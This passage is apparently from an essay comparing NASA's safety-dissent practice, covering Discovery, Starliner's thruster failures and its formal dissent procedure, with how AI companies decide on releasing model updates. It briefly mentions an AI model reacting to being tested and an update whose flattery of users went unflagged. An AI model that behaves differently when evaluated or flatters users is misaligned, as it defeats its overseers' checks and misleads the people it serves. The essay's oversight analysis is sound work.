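Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. That is very weak evidence that Griffin was right, because a flight with a 4% risk of disaster ends safely 96% of the time. Suppose an engineer had thought a 4% risk and a 0.1% risk equally likely. After one safe flight, she should put the chance of the higher figure at 49%. She would learn much more from how much foam came off and where it hit. A company that releases an AI update over an objection could likewise look for near misses and attempts that safeguards stopped, rather than treat an uneventful month as proof that the update is safe.

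### Starliner: a return without the crew

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. On the approach, five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. Controllers got four working again, but helium was also leaking from the propulsion system. Boeing and NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner.

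Engineers fired a thruster of the same kind on the ground, copying the pattern of use in flight. Heat made a small Teflon seal swell, which could restrict the flow of propellant. This was a plausible cause of the failures, but when controllers briefly fired the thrusters in orbit, nearly all performed well again. If swollen seals were to blame, it was unclear why the thrusters had recovered, and engineers could not predict from the ground test whether they would fail again during the longer firings needed to return to Earth.

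Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew back safely, but NASA considered the uncertainty too great and decided on 24 August to return the capsule empty. Boeing had to give NASA enough confidence in the thrusters to put people on board, though it did not have to prove that they would work perfectly. Thiokol's engineers had expected the same burden of proof in 1986. Caution was also less disruptive for NASA because the astronauts could wait for a seat on a SpaceX capsule. OpenAI had prepared a similar fallback in 2024, when it kept an already tested version of GPT-4o ready in case the newer one failed its tests.

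Starliner landed safely without its astronauts in September, 93 days after launch, and they came home in March 2025. The landing does not show that NASA was wrong, for the same reason that Discovery's return did not show that Griffin was right, although Boeing could cite it in support of its position.

In February 2026, NASA released a 311-page investigation of Starliner's crewed test flight and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). The investigators found weaknesses in NASA's oversight as well as in the capsule's propulsion system (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it and launched two people in it (Ex Terra,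 *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*).

The investigation also cited leadership failures and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'*. The wish to keep two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational choices, according to the news aggregator Particle's summary, *NASA Designates Boeing’s Crewed Starliner Test a Type A Mishap*. That was a legitimate aim, but it gave NASA a reason to want Starliner to succeed. NASA still made the cautious choice about the return, so a sound decision does not prove that an organisation handled the disagreement well.

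### NASA's procedure for formal dissent

By the time of the Starliner flight, NASA had a detailed procedure for such disagreements. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia had recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme's costs and schedule. NASA now gives "technical authority" to selected people in engineering, safety, and health and medicine. They work alongside a project but report through their own chain to the chief engineer, the chief of safety or the chief medical officer. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, their funding is also separate from the project's. The agency reviewed the arrangement in 2018 and decided to keep the separate funding (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018).

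Anyone on a team who disagrees with a decision can accept it anyway or raise a formal dissent. Under the rules that NASA (2024) issued for the year from December 2024, a dissent goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter puts the objection on record, and it goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision.
2. If there is time, the two sides write one document together. It sets out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and what each side recommends. In urgent cases they can present this orally and write it up afterwards.
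3. Management answers in writing. The dissenter gets a copy, and the answer becomes part of the project's record.
4. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster route to the top.

Sending the objection up two levels prevents a manager in Mulloy's position from declaring it resolved on his own. The joint document could also have exposed the gap in Thiokol's data, because the two sides would have had to agree on which flights to include.

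The procedure still favours the project in some ways. The project manager must agree to the appointment of the engineer who holds technical authority over the project. While a dispute between the two is unresolved, the manager may "proceed at risk" after informing the next level up. The procedure covers contractors only as far as their contracts provide, so an engineer in Boisjoly's position would not automatically have the right to appeal within NASA.

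### What an AI company could copy

The joint document would be the easiest part to adopt. In the earlier example, it would have shown the decision-maker at once that the two reviewers disagreed only about how common such flaws were. At OpenAI in April 2025, a joint document could have replaced "felt slightly off" with a specific claim about flattery and a way to check it.

A company could also record a go or no-go, with reasons, from each group of safety staff, as NASA did for STS-121. The decision-maker could then answer each no-go in writing. OpenAI's current rules require neither step.

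The right to appeal needs more adaptation. At NASA an objection can pass through several levels before it reaches the administrator, but at an AI company it may start one level below the chief executive. The last appeal would have to go to a body other than the chief executive's office, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Outside evaluators would need the same right in their contracts.

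Separate funding would be harder because every budget in a company depends on the company's revenue. The board could still set the safety budget for several years at a time and approve senior safety appointments. An executive whose release those staff opposed could then not cut their budget or replace them.

"Proceed at risk" suits updates that the company can quickly roll back, but not the publication of a model's weights.

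### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies release updates far more often than NASA launches crews. The readiness review for STS-121 took two days. If a company held one like it for 100 updates a year, its leaders would spend 200 days in meetings, so they would have to reserve full reviews for the riskiest updates. Formal dissent is easier to use at this pace because it takes time only when someone objects. Frequent releases also let a company build a record of each objector's accuracy much faster than NASA can.

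Spaceflight engineers also understand much more about what they are testing than AI developers do. They can chill an O-ring or put a foam ramp in a wind tunnel and trust that the part is not reacting to being tested, which an AI model may do. Even so, they could not fully explain why the old ramps held together or why Starliner's thrusters recovered. Safety staff at an AI company will more often have an objection they cannot quantify. If the company requires proof of danger, it will dismiss more well-founded warnings than NASA would.

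Astronauts choose to fly knowing that spaceflight is dangerous, but they may not know about a particular fault. John Young, who headed NASA's astronaut office in 1986, spoke of "the secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of the problem (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident). The people an AI update could harm may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. They also take no part in the review, so someone on the safety staff would have to represent them.

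O'Connor and Scolese could accept being overruled because they believed the crew had somewhere to shelter. Safety staff at an AI company could reason the same way about an update if rolling it back would stop the harm. If an update could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the people at risk would have no such protection, and an objector would have much more reason to appeal.
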